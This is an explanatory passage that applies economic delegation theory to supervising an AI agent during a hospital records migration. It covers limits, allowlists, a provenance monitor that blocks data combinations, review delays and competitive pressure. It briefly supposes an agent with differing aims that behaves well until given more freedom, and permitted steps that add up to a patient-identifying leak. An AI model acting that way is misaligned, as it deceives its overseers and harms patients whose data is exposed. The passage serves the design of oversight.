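Economists have studied how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). The principal cannot pay the agent according to what it chooses, but can limit its options. The agent then picks the permitted option it likes best.

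Suppose the pharmacy has to go offline during the migration. The right length of time could be anything from zero to ten hours, all equally likely, and only the agent knows which. The agent prefers to take b hours longer than the director would want, perhaps because a longer window makes its work easier. If her loss grows with the square of the error, her best rule is a maximum of

10 − b hours

as long as b is at most 5. With b = 1, the maximum is nine hours. The agent reaches that limit only when the right length is between eight and ten hours, and the average of those cases is nine, so the limit is correct on average whenever it applies.

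| Extra time the agent prefers | Best limit | Typical error with the limit | Typical error with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | at most 9 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 3 hours | at most 7 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 5 hours | 5 hours in every case | 2.9 hours | 5.0 hours |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

The range widens as the agent's interests come closer to the principal's, and an agent with exactly her interests should have no limit. When the agent prefers five or more extra hours, she does best to ignore its knowledge and choose five hours herself. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek extended the theory in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), showing that a single unbroken range is the best form of limit if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise, the best set of permitted choices can have gaps.

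This advice is hard to apply to an AI, because the person supervising it has to know how far its aims differ from hers before she can set the limits. If the director were sure that the agent prefers one extra hour, her best limit would be nine hours. If she instead thinks there is a 90% chance that it prefers one extra hour and a 10% chance that it prefers nine, her best limit drops to about seven and a half. A small chance of serious disagreement therefore leads her to restrict the agent a good deal more, even though it probably shares most of her aims.

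Watching the agent's choices may not settle the principal's doubts. If it takes the pharmacy offline for six hours, she can't tell whether it should have been five or three, because only the agent knew the right length. She could widen the limits as the agent builds a good record, but good behaviour within narrow limits is weak evidence of what it would do within wide ones. An agent with different aims might behave well until it had more freedom. She would learn more from an outside check, such as an expert's estimate afterwards of the right length, than from a record of the agent's choices.

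Holmström's theory also assumes that she knows what she and the agent might disagree about. She can cap the hours offline because she suspects the agent wants more of them. If its aims differ on something she has not thought of, such as how long to keep old records, the cap does not help. When agreement is in doubt, it is safer to set tight limits wherever the hospital could not correct the agent's mistakes afterwards, and looser ones elsewhere.

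### Harm that stays within the limits

No list of limits covers harms that nobody foresaw. The director could add a general rule, such as "do nothing I would object to", but an agent could follow it only by knowing her values well, which limits were meant to make unnecessary. Alternatively, she could list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Magentic-UI offers this for web browsing. The user can name the websites the agent may visit, and it must ask before opening any other. The agent then asks before taking an action that nobody foresaw, but it also asks more often, and it can still do harm with the actions on the list.

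Permitted steps can also add up to something the principal would have forbidden. Suppose the agent sends a software supplier one test file with patient numbers, sexes and dates of birth, and later another with patient numbers and postcodes. Neither file contains names, but matching them by patient number could identify many of the hospital's patients. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that sex, date of birth and five-digit postcode together would uniquely identify 87% of Americans, although a later estimate was 63%.

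Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers approved many requests to send forbidden data, also built a program to catch such combinations. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, so a report built from raw invoices stays marked as such. Before an important action, it compares the combined effect with what the user allowed. If the record is incomplete, the program reports the result as unknown, and the system blocks the action as it would a violation.

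The program detected 89% of 120 violations in the researchers' tests. When it could also block actions, the share of attempts in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43% to 5%, with a small loss in legitimate work. The tests covered a limited set of office tasks. The program can enforce only restrictions the user has stated, so it would let both files through if the director's rule banned sending names but not postcodes.

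People did less well when a violation depended on links across several steps. Volunteers approved seven of thirty such unsafe requests, whether they saw a plain log of events or a statement of the combined consequence. For these violations, an automatic record seems a better safeguard than a better-written prompt.

### Slowing the agent to human pace

The hospital could also give the director more time. With the payoffs used earlier, a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one loses 10. If one plan in twenty is bad and a full reading always reveals it, reading prevents an average loss of 0.5 per plan. Waiting for her to read is therefore worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than half the value of a good migration. If only one plan in a hundred is bad, that loss must be less than a tenth of the value.

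Delay can also cause harm. If the old system no longer receives security updates, using it for another month gives attackers more time to steal records. An agent can also be too slow to be worth using. Slowness was the main complaint in the Magentic-UI study, and one participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

Competition makes waiting harder. Suppose two companies sell records systems, and each earns 3 if both let people review their agents' work properly. If one drops the review, it releases products sooner, wins customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both drop it, faults reduce their earnings to 2 each. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by dropping the review, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. Hospitals face less of this pressure, because patients rarely choose a hospital for how quickly it replaces its software.

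Financial markets show both a race for speed and a possible way to slow it. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same US share index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed to compete for the same profits. The paper proposed that exchanges match orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that a tiny lead in speed would be worth almost nothing. A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to approve a trade, but a common rule lets everyone slow down without losing to a faster rival. A regulator could similarly require every hospital to keep its old records for thirty days after a migration.

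The director could avoid slowing the whole plan by letting the agent carry out every step the hospital can undo and holding only the twelve irreversible ones for thirty days. The hospital would pay to store and secure the old records for another month. The allergy check at step 702 would then run while those records still existed, even if nobody had noticed that the plan scheduled the deletion before the check.
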